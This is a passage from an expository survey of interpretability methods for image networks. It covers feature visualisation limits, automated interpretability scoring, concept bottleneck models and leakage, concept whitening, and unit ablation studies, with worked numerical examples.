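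Stronger assumptions about the function help little. Knowing that it never falls as x increases, which is true of both examples, doesn't improve the guarantee. If the function is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, the guaranteed error still can't be smaller than a quarter of the range. The extremes determine the whole function if it is constant or a straight line with a single input, but no vision network is that simple. Natural exemplars have the same limits, because two units can share their strongest photographs and differ on all the others.

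People in the experiments nevertheless predicted activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person can read the images for one unit correctly even though it is possible to construct another unit with the same extreme images for which that reading is wrong. Nobody can currently tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. The matching task was also easier than the problem in the theorem, because both test photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activation range.

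The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce such units, though Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open. The accuracy of 82% suggests that the extreme images for most GoogLeNet units do resemble other images that strongly activate them. The drop at the 99th percentile shows that the lack of a guarantee matters in practice, since the two extremes reveal little about the values in between. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to form hypotheses about a unit, not to confirm them, and always looking at natural exemplars too.

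### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the matching task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their machine interpretability score uses DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar people would find two images.

Let E₊ be the strongly activating reference images and E₋ the weakly activating ones. For a test photograph q, s(q, E) is its average similarity to the images in E. The program calculates how much better each of the two test photographs fits the strong references than the weak ones:

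Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)

It then converts the difference between the strongly activating photograph q₊ and the weakly activating one q₋ into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ( α · [Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)] )

The score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs. The paper gives α as 0.16, but its reported scores reach 0.99. Since the similarities lie between −1 and 1, multiplying the difference by 0.16 could never produce a score above 0.66. Dividing it by 0.16 would fit the reported scores. For example, if q₊ has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, Δ(q₊) is 0.2. If q₋ has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4, Δ(q₋) is −0.1. The difference is 0.3, and σ(0.3/0.16) is about 0.87.

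The score correlated at 0.80 with the human scores of individual units. Because only about 30 people judged each unit, even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then tested the score on units that people had not yet judged, choosing the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. As predicted, 236 new participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with random units in between.

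They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. With this many networks, the negative relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, which the comparison of nine networks was too small to show. An exploratory test of sparse autoencoders found no systematic improvement over a layer's own units.

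Like the test it replaces, the automated score mainly concerns extreme images and doesn't reveal what they have in common. A unit that responds to plain blue could get an excellent score. This would become a problem if researchers trained networks to raise the score, as Zimmermann and colleagues hope to do, because simple colour units might be the easiest way to raise it.

### Why detector counts and people disagree

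Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors in ResNet than in GoogLeNet or AlexNet, but neither people nor the machine score rated any newer network above GoogLeNet. The human results conflict with the detector counts for ResNet and DenseNet, which both had more unique detectors than GoogLeNet but whose units people found no easier to interpret. The rise from AlexNet to GoogLeNet doesn't conflict with the human results, because AlexNet wasn't among the nine networks that people judged.

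Part of the reason is that one method counts the concepts a layer covers, while the other averages how clear its units are. If 40% of the units in every layer were easy to interpret, a layer of 1,024 units would have about 410 of them and a layer of 2,048 would have about 820. The wider layer could cover more concepts even though its typical unit was no clearer. This is consistent with ResNet having fewer unique object detectors per unit than AlexNet.

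It doesn't fit the share of units that were detectors. In the networks trained on ImageNet, 42% of the units in ResNet's last convolutional layer detected objects, compared with 19% in AlexNet's, so the average unit had also become more likely to match an object in Broden. There are no equally exact figures for GoogLeNet, so it is unclear whether this also holds from GoogLeNet to ResNet.

Layer width might also affect the averages. According to Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, wider convolutional and linear layers tend to have higher machine scores, which fits the idea that layers with more units rely less on superposition. But width doesn't seem to be decisive, since ResNet has wide layers and still did not score higher than GoogLeNet. Wider layers also tend to be deeper in a network, so the effects of width and depth are hard to separate.

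The choice of layers is a more serious difference. Bau and colleagues compared only the last convolutional layers, whereas the human study sampled units from many depths. A network can improve in its last layers without improving on average. This seems to have happened in the two networks trained on images with text, where later layers had clearly higher human scores than earlier ones. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the relationship between depth and human scores was much weaker, so the choice of layers can't easily explain its result.

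The sampling may also have favoured GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel took its units only from the ends of its blocks, but included convolutional and normalisation layers in the other convolutional networks. Normalisation layers have slightly lower machine scores than convolutional ones. GoogLeNet still came first in the automated comparison, which reduces this problem by covering nearly all layers of every network.

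The difference between a fixed vocabulary and free judgement probably matters most. A unit counts in Network Dissection only if it overlaps with something in Broden, whereas in the matching task people can use any visible similarity, named or not. A unit for vertical rails can therefore fail Network Dissection and pass the matching task. Broden does include colours, but the 0.5% threshold makes it hard for a common colour to become a label, while people can easily match blue images to blue images.

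Results from different stages of training support this explanation. In AlexNet, the number of concepts with a detector more than doubled from an early stage to the end of training. In a ResNet-50, the machine score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined over the remaining 99 passes. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suspect that the network first learns simple features such as colours and shapes, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A layer full of units for green and blue would do well in the matching task, but Network Dissection would find many detectors for grass and sky and few different concepts, as MIT CSAIL did early in AlexNet's training.

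The two results come from different networks and training sets, and none of these studies scored the same units both ways. A researcher could do this for the 767 units with published human scores by running the Broden images through the nine networks. The next step would be to check whether the units that people found easy but Network Dissection didn't label respond mainly to colours, textures and unnamed shapes. If the mismatch remained after excluding those units and comparing only last layers, the vocabulary and the choice of layers couldn't be its main causes.

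## Building a network around named concepts

The methods so far look for concepts in a network that was trained without them. In a concept bottleneck model, the designers choose the concepts first and train one unit to predict each of them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern image networks.

### Predicting the concepts, then the class

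The model has two parts. A concept predictor g turns the image x into one score for each of k concepts, and a class predictor f computes the class from those scores alone. To build such a model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer to k units and add a loss that penalises each unit for differing from its concept's label. The training images therefore need concept labels as well as class labels. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

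- In independent training, g learns the concepts from images, and f learns the class from the true concept labels. In use, f receives g's predictions instead.
- In sequential training, g learns in the same way, but f learns from g's predictions and can adapt to their errors.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

L_Y is the loss for the class y, L_C is the loss for each concept label cⱼ, and λ sets the weight of the concept losses, so λ = 0 gives an ordinary network.

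Koh and colleagues tested all three on two tasks. The first was grading osteoarthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten features such as bone spurs. The second was recognising 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 attributes such as "black wing". The table gives the root mean square error for the knee grades and the share of wrong answers for the birds.

| Training | Knee grade | Bird species | Bird attributes |
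|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network. On the birds, it reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Linear probes on the ordinary network made almost three times as many errors on the attributes as the bottleneck units did, so training a network only on species doesn't necessarily make these attributes easy for a linear probe to detect.

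A bottleneck can also reduce reliance on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the bottleneck models in 48% to 50%. Each attribute belongs to several species, so the bottleneck units were trained on it against several backgrounds. The background still affected them somewhat, since attribute errors were about 7%, roughly twice the rate on the original photographs.

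### Correcting a concept

If f depends only on the concept scores, a person who sees a mistake in them can correct it and let the model recompute the class. Suppose an invented model decides between two species:

score of A = 2 × black wing + hooked beak
score of B = 2 × brown wing + hooked beak

In a sunlit photograph, the model predicts 0.3 for "black wing", 0.7 for "brown wing" and 0.9 for "hooked beak". Species A scores 1.5 and species B scores 2.3, so the softmax gives B a probability of 69%. A birdwatcher who can't name the species can still see that the wing is black. When she sets "black wing" to 1 and "brown wing" to 0, A's score rises to 2.9, B's falls to 0.9, and A's probability becomes 88%.

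Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying the true labels from the dataset. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten features reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, accuracy didn't rise much until several groups of attributes had been corrected, partly because the program chose the groups at random. Real experts sometimes misjudge a feature, so these results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge for the birds.

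Interventions worked best after independent training, in which f learned from true labels. In the sequential and joint bird models, f receives an unbounded score for each attribute instead of a probability, so there is no obvious value for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the unit's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, but using probabilities raised the error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%. In a joint X-ray model with a very small λ, replacing the predicted features with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate, so the model's units evidently represented something other than the features they were named after.

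### What the alignment of a trained unit means

The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) points out that each concept in a bottleneck has its own unit from the start, whereas Network Dissection names units after training. If a bottleneck's "black wing" unit responds to black wings, that shows only that the training worked. Finding 112 matched units in a layer designed to have 112 of them is therefore not evidence of what ordinary networks learn.

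Alignment scores still suggest a useful test, which is whether a unit uses the part of the image where the concept is. Koh and colleagues checked whether a unit gives the right answer for the whole image, and a unit can do that without using that part. A "black tail" unit might respond to the head if birds with black tails usually have black heads. Researchers can't measure this directly with IoU, because a bottleneck unit produces one number per image and has no activation map, so they have to find out which pixels affect that number.

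### Whether the units look in the right place

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used integrated gradients to give each pixel a share of a unit's output. This method adds up the unit's gradients along a path from a noise image to the photograph. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, after both joint and independent training. The maps for "leg colour" left out the legs, and two other gradient methods gave the same result. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that such maps may not suit bottleneck models.

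*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's prediction for a concept depends only on the part of the photograph that determines the concept, a property called locality. The researchers blacked out either that part or the part for an unrelated concept, and measured how much the prediction changed on a scale from 0 to 1. For birds, the average change was 0.113 with the relevant part covered and 0.107 with an unrelated part covered. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail hidden. The difference was larger for everyday objects such as bowls and spoons, where the average changes were 0.144 and 0.095 respectively.

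The size of these changes is hard to interpret. The 112 attributes form 28 groups of alternatives, such as the possible wing colours, so at most about a quarter are present in any bird. If a bird's "red tail" score is already near zero, covering the tail can hardly lower it. But this applies equally to both kinds of mask, and if a model used the right part, its scores should still have changed much more when that part was covered.

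The bird labels probably contribute to the problem. Individual annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. A crow whose wings are out of view still has the label "black wing", and a unit can only predict that label from the rest of the bird. With 200 species, the training images also contain at most 200 combinations of the 112 attributes, too few to separate each attribute from the features that appear with it. Raman and colleagues found that training on more varied combinations made concept predictions more consistent.

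They also tested images of squares and triangles in which the shape at one position gave no information about the others. The concept predictors classified every shape correctly, yet changing the pixels outside a shape's position could still alter the prediction for that shape by at least 0.4 on average, and by over 0.9 in seven-layer networks. These are worst-case figures, because a program searched for the most damaging change, with no limit on its size. They show that the rest of the image could affect the units, but not that it would do so in an ordinary picture.

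### How a concept score can reveal the class

A unit can also look in the right place and pass on more than its concept. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose crows and ravens are equally common and all have black wings. The true value of "black wing" is 1 for both species, so it can't distinguish them. If the unit gives crows 0.95 and ravens 0.85, it is right about every wing, but the class predictor can separate the species perfectly with

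100 × (black wing − 0.9)

This equals 5 for a crow and −5 for a raven, which means a probability of 99.3% for the correct species.

Joint training strongly favours this arrangement. With the usual logarithmic loss, scores of 0.95 and 0.85 instead of 1 add an average of 0.11 to the concept loss, and weighting by the λ of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for birds reduces this to 0.001, while the class loss falls from 0.69, the value for guessing, to less than 0.01. The arrangement also spoils interventions. If a birdwatcher confirms that a raven's wing is black and sets the score to 1, the model changes its correct answer to "crow".

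Margeloiu and colleagues found signs of this in the knee X-rays by training bottlenecks with a single feature. Averaged over the ten features, predicting the grade from one feature's true value gave an error of 0.69. The independent models had a similar error of 0.68, but the joint models had an error of only 0.47. The joint model with all ten features reached 0.42, so a single unit that supposedly stood for one feature had carried most of the information the joint model needed.

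Separate training doesn't fully prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to recognise the concepts "4" and "5" on handwritten digits that included neither. They trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. The true label for both concepts was always 0, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A score depends on how close an image is to the concept's boundary, so it carries some information about which other digit the image shows.

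Their second example used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the class was positive if at least two were present. The true values of two concepts determine the class if they agree and leave even odds if they don't, which gives an AUC of 0.875. A joint bottleneck with units for only those two concepts reached 0.999. Each unit also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, so the model had split information about the third concept between the two units.

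Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between crows and ravens. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about an image. They also see a practical use for leakage, because if the scores predict the class much better than the true concept labels do, the list of concepts probably needs revising.

### Turning a finished network into a bottleneck

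Labelling every training image with concepts is expensive. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) avoids this by finding a CAV for each concept in a trained network, using 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. The images can come from another dataset. The experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, used 170 concepts from Broden, and the COCO-Stuff experiment also used Broden concepts. These bottlenecks therefore use the same labels as Network Dissection but match concepts to directions instead of units.

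An image's score for a concept is (z · v)/‖v‖², where z is the image's activations and v is the concept's CAV. For z = (3, 1) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the score is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3. A linear classifier with few non-zero weights then predicts the class from the scores. If the concepts aren't sufficient, a hybrid version adds a second linear classifier that uses all of z to correct the first classifier's errors.

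| Task | Measure | Original network | Bottleneck | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| Birds | accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC | AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the pure bottleneck as comparable to the original model on every dataset except CIFAR-100. That is generous for CIFAR-10 and ISIC, where performance drops by 0.111 and 0.085. The hybrid recovers nearly all of the lost performance, but on CIFAR-100, 16 percentage points of its accuracy come from unnamed activations. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes using such activations as trading faithfulness for accuracy. Yuksekgonul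 and colleagues say that the hybrid's correction mostly takes effect when the bottleneck is wrong, and that users can switch it off to see how well the concepts perform alone.

The scores also inherit the weaknesses of CAVs. If the "dog" direction partly detects gardens, the classifier's weight for "dog" will partly reflect the influence of gardens. Good accuracy also doesn't show that the named directions were the right ones. A sensible baseline would be 170 random directions, since Mahinpei and colleagues recovered so much from random concepts.

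CLIP can replace the labelled images. It places text and images in the same space, so the vector for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept's direction. Using CLIP raised the pure bottleneck's accuracy to 0.833 on CIFAR-10 and 0.600 on CIFAR-100. The concept lists were also longer, with 206 and 527 concepts, so some of the gain may come from having more directions.

Label-free bottlenecks, introduced in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen et al., 2023), use CLIP to train the units. According to *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), the language model GPT-3 first lists important features for each class, and a filter removes near-duplicates. Training then adjusts a new layer on top of the already trained network until each unit's activations across many images resemble CLIP's scores for one concept. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) instead searches for a word that fits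 each existing unit.

According to *Backdooring CLIP*, the label-free method maintains the original network's accuracy. But Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes that in published results label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. On the bird dataset, Raman and colleagues measured 74.6% accuracy for a label-free model and 67.1% for their standard bottleneck. The label-free model did no better on locality, since covering the right part changed its predictions by 0.053 and covering a wrong part changed them by 0.052. CLIP scores the image as a whole, so the training doesn't require a "long tail" unit to respond to the tail itself.

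Automatically generated concept lists can also be very long. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), one related method used up to 10,000 concepts for ImageNet, which makes its decisions hard to explain. Label-free bottlenecks reduce this problem by giving most concepts a weight of zero for any one class.

### Rotating a layer towards chosen concepts

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, align a layer's axes with concepts without requiring the network to predict the class from those concepts alone. They object to matching single units to concepts because a unit may hold only part of the network's information about a concept, and to linear probes because these rely on the layer keeping concepts apart, which ordinary training does not require.

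Their module first whitens the layer, which means that it subtracts the average activations and removes the correlations between units. Suppose two units each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6. Their activations then have a variance of 1.6 along one diagonal and 0.4 along the other. Dividing by the square roots, 1.26 and 0.63, makes the variance 1 in every direction. Any rotation of whitened activations is still white, so the module is free to choose the rotation that suits the concepts. It looks for perpendicular axes q₁ to qₖ that maximise

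Σⱼ (average of qⱼ · z over the images of concept j)

where z is now an image's whitened activations. After every 20 batches of ordinary training, the program updates the rotation using separate images of the concepts. The module replaces a batch normalisation layer, which usually comes just before a ReLU. Later layers can't simply undo a rotation there, so Chen and colleagues retrain the network for one pass through the data.

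They tested it on Places365 with three concepts at a time, represented by cropped photographs of objects such as aeroplanes and beds.

| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Accuracy hardly changed, as one might expect when only three axes have an assigned concept and the class predictor can use all the others. But the named axes explain the network's decisions less well than a bottleneck would, because those decisions may depend little on them.

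Naming an axis after a concept also doesn't guarantee that it represents that concept. In the 16th layer of a ResNet-18, the ten strongest images on the "aeroplane" axis all fitted the name, but in the second layer, most showed a white or grey object on a blue background. An early layer can't recognise aeroplanes however it is rotated, so training aligns the axis with the closest thing the layer can represent. Chen and colleagues regard this as useful because it shows how a concept develops through the network.

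Chen and colleagues also divided the similarity of activations between different concepts by the similarity within a concept. The ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 with their module. This is weak evidence for the rotation, because rotating a layer doesn't change the angles between its activation vectors. The improvement probably comes from the whitening, especially from subtracting the average activation across all images.

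Whitening does not prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a network to decide whether a digit was less than 4, with axes for "1" and "2", and could still predict "1", "2" or "3" from any of the axes. One value can determine another even when the two are uncorrelated. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x determines x², but their correlation is 0.

### Whether leakage has to go

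*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of leakage based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example of crows and ravens, the true value of "black wing" gives 0 bits of information about the species and the unit's score gives 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit. In real models, researchers have to estimate these quantities by training further classifiers. Makonnen and colleagues found that the choice of classifier affects how stable the result is, and they validated the measure mainly on synthetic data.

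*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage more directly. It trains one classifier on the true concept values and another on the predicted ones, starting with the concepts least related to the class, and compares their scores. As an example of leakage, it describes a model that predicted "male" and had encoded the name of a basketball team in its concept "young".

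*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, including three that change how concepts are represented or scored. Concept embedding models (CEMs) represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score, probabilistic concept bottleneck models (ProbCBMs) use a probability distribution over such lists, and energy-based concept bottleneck models (ECBMs) score how well concepts and classes fit together. Concept-task leakage is the extra information a predicted concept carries about the class, and inter-concept leakage is the extra information two predicted concepts carry about each other.

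| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The figures come from a single training run, but they agree with *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which warns that the richer representations of CEMs tend to increase leakage. The ECBM predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so its near-zero values aren't a success. A leakage score is informative only if the class prediction depends on the concepts.

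Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped to develop CEMs, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage can't use anything missing from the list. He trained bird models with only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independently trained bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy, while a hybrid with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3%. The hybrid predicted the attributes almost as well, with an AUC of 0.937 against the bottleneck's 0.939.

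He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack but leaves each concept's own information where people can change it. To encourage this, he adds a loss for the class prediction the model makes when the true concept values replace the predicted ones. The model then learns to rely on the concept units for what they can provide and on the other units for the rest. After this training, several leaky designs that had barely responded to corrections did respond, including the hybrid with 500 extra units.

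Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.3 of its five with the independent bottleneck, about as many as two independent bottlenecks shared with each other (4.5). Without the additional loss, the hybrid shared 2.0. He concludes that there is little reason to call one model interpretable and not the other.

However, the largest weights don't show how much influence 500 other units have in total. If all values lie between 0 and 1, five concepts with weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a class score, while 500 unnamed units with weights of 0.05 can add 25. The rise from 47.6% to 73.3% suggests that the unnamed units determine the prediction in many cases. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts only partly explain such a model, but points out that a leak-free model with the same incomplete list explains no more and is much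 less accurate.

He also concedes that leakage can severely weaken interventions when new images differ from the training images. He doesn't try to refute the concern that leakage lets a model exploit accidental correlations, but he regards this as a problem of neural networks in general. The birds with shuffled backgrounds would be a good test of this reply, because an unnamed unit can pass information about the background directly to the class prediction. The bottleneck of Koh and colleagues made that harder.

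## Removing units to see whether the network uses them

In a strict concept bottleneck, the class prediction depends only on the named units. An ordinary network has no such restriction, so it may contain a unit that matches a concept and never use it. Suppose a unit marks every lamp exactly, but all the weights leading from it to later layers are zero. Removing the unit would not change the network's answers, even though its alignment score is 1, a linear probe can detect lamps from it without error, and activation maximisation could produce a clear picture of a lamp.

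The three methods can't show whether the network uses a unit, because they examine what activates the unit and not how it affects the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, point out that a highly active unit can lower the output for a class. Changing the image doesn't show whether the network uses the unit either. *LINE* reports that erasing a volcano or a steam train from photographs reduced the activations of two units in a ResNet-50 to near zero. This supports the units' labels, but the network might recognise volcanoes just as well without the volcano unit.

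### Setting a unit to zero

In an ablation, a researcher fixes a unit's activation at a constant value for every image, leaves the rest of the network alone and measures accuracy again, usually without retraining. The constant is typically zero or the unit's mean. The loss for a class c is

D(c) = accuracy on c before ablation − accuracy on c after ablation

If every class has the same number of test images, the loss in overall accuracy is the average of D(c) over all classes. Ablation removes a unit's whole contribution, whereas TCAV's sensitivity score measures the effect of a very small step.

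The constant that replaces a unit's output affects how much damage the removal does. Suppose a bed unit has the value 5 in the tenth of images that show a bed and 0 in the rest, so its mean is 0.5. Setting it to 0 gives later layers the value they normally receive when there is no bed. Setting it to 0.5 gives them a value the unit never has, one that weakly signals a bed in every image. This may be why Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting units to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

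Zero is a less natural replacement value for a component whose activation is rarely or never zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a study of language models, warns that zeros can push a model far outside its usual range of activations. It prefers the mean, or the component's activation on a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) considers using the constant that minimises the model's loss, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

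### Class-selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit with averages of 6 and 2 has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that is active on only one class has a selectivity of 1.

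One study removed units one at a time from three kinds of network and measured the rise in test loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. This negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were again no more important than others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that a trained ResNet-50 lost less accuracy when its most selective units were removed first than when units were removed in random order.

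Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying networks through highly selective units or through images generated for single units may be misleading. They added that the result might not apply to selectivity for features, because they hadn't measured it.

This caveat matters for Network Dissection because a unit's class selectivity and concept alignment can differ widely. Suppose a unit marks trees perfectly, so its IoU with "tree" is 1, and 150 of 365 scene classes contain trees. If its average activation is 4 in each of those classes and 0 in the others, μ_rest is about 1.6 and its class selectivity is only 0.42. Conversely, a unit that responds to an unnamed pattern found in only one class has a selectivity of 1 but may match no concept in Broden.

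### Large losses in a few classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but also measured the drop in accuracy for each class. Unit 115 in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places365 responds to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy for the class "waterfall" by 50 points. More than half of the units in conv5, when removed, reduced accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class, while no unit's removal reduced overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

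These losses barely show in overall accuracy because it averages over 365 classes. A fall of 23 points in one class lowers it by 23/365 = 0.06 points. Removing a unit that reduced accuracy on one class from 100% to 0 would lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 points, while removing a unit that contributed 1 point to every class would lower it by 1 point. Measured by overall accuracy, units that help many classes a little can therefore look more important than units that help one class a lot. In the same AlexNet, removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but caused a larger drop in the class most affected.

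Averaging explains less of the results for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes, so a loss of 50 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by a noticeable 5 points. In those networks, other units may have carried the same information, and early units may have detected simple patterns that every class needs.

Picking out the class that loses the most accuracy, among 365, also makes a unit seem more important than it is. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class in Places. If removing a unit changed whether the network was right for 10% of them, with gains and losses equally likely, the change in accuracy for one class would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The largest loss among 365 classes would then typically be between 6 and 7 points by chance alone.

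Comparing units with random directions helps to rule this out, because the same bias affects both. To remove a random direction, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated the layer back. In both AlexNet and a ResNet-18, removing a unit caused a larger loss in the worst-affected class than removing a random direction did. The earlier rotation experiment showed that units match concepts better than random directions do, and this one shows that particular classes also depend more on units.

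Removing several units together had a much larger effect. Zhou and colleagues chose a class and repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on it. Averaged over the classes, accuracy fell by about 28 points after five units were removed and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference.

### Do the labels predict the damage?

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* connects these losses to the units' labels. Bau and colleagues labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365, using a threshold of 1% and masks from a segmentation model instead of human outlines. They then removed each unit separately and recorded how much accuracy each class lost. For "ski resort", the four most important units had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

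| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two accuracies are on different scales. For "ski resort", the network only has to distinguish ski resorts from all other scenes, with both groups weighted equally, so chance is 50%. If it almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, an accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. Removing four units reduces that share to 28%, and removing 20 to 7%.

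The result was similar across all 365 classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on separate images, so the effect doesn't come from picking units that looked important by chance.

This is strong evidence that the network relies on these units, but weaker evidence that it relies on them as detectors of snow or trees. Bau and colleagues chose the units for the damage that removing them caused and only then looked at their labels, and a link such as the one between houses and ski resorts is easy to explain afterwards. Zhou and colleagues came closer to a real prediction. They trained a classifier to predict which class a unit matters to most, given only the unit's IoU with every Broden concept. Trained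 on the conv5 units of three AlexNets, it was right for 38.7% of the units in two others.

Picking one of the 365 classes at random would be right 0.3% of the time, although always naming the most common answer might do better. The labels are therefore quite informative about a unit's role, but they were no better than class selectivity, which gave 38.1%. The difference is three of the 512 test units.

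Bau and colleagues also found that units that ranked among the four most important for many classes had higher alignment scores than units that mattered to one class or none. This makes sense if the best-aligned units detect objects that many scenes share, such as trees. The finding is another reason not to treat class selectivity as a substitute for alignment.

In one test from the same study, the researchers did choose units by their labels. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to produce realistic images of churches. When they removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, the area of trees in 10,000 generated images fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed in place, and the network filled in walls that the trees had covered. Forcing 20 door units to be active added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky.

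These units clearly help produce what their labels name, though removing them left almost half of the tree area. In a classifier, the equivalent experiment would be to choose units by their IoU with "bed", state in advance which classes should lose accuracy when those units are removed, and compare the loss with that from removing equally active units with other labels.

### Training networks with fewer selective units

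Ablation can show that a finished network relies on a unit, but not that the network had to develop such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this second question by changing class selectivity during training. They minimised

classification loss − α × (average class selectivity)

A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

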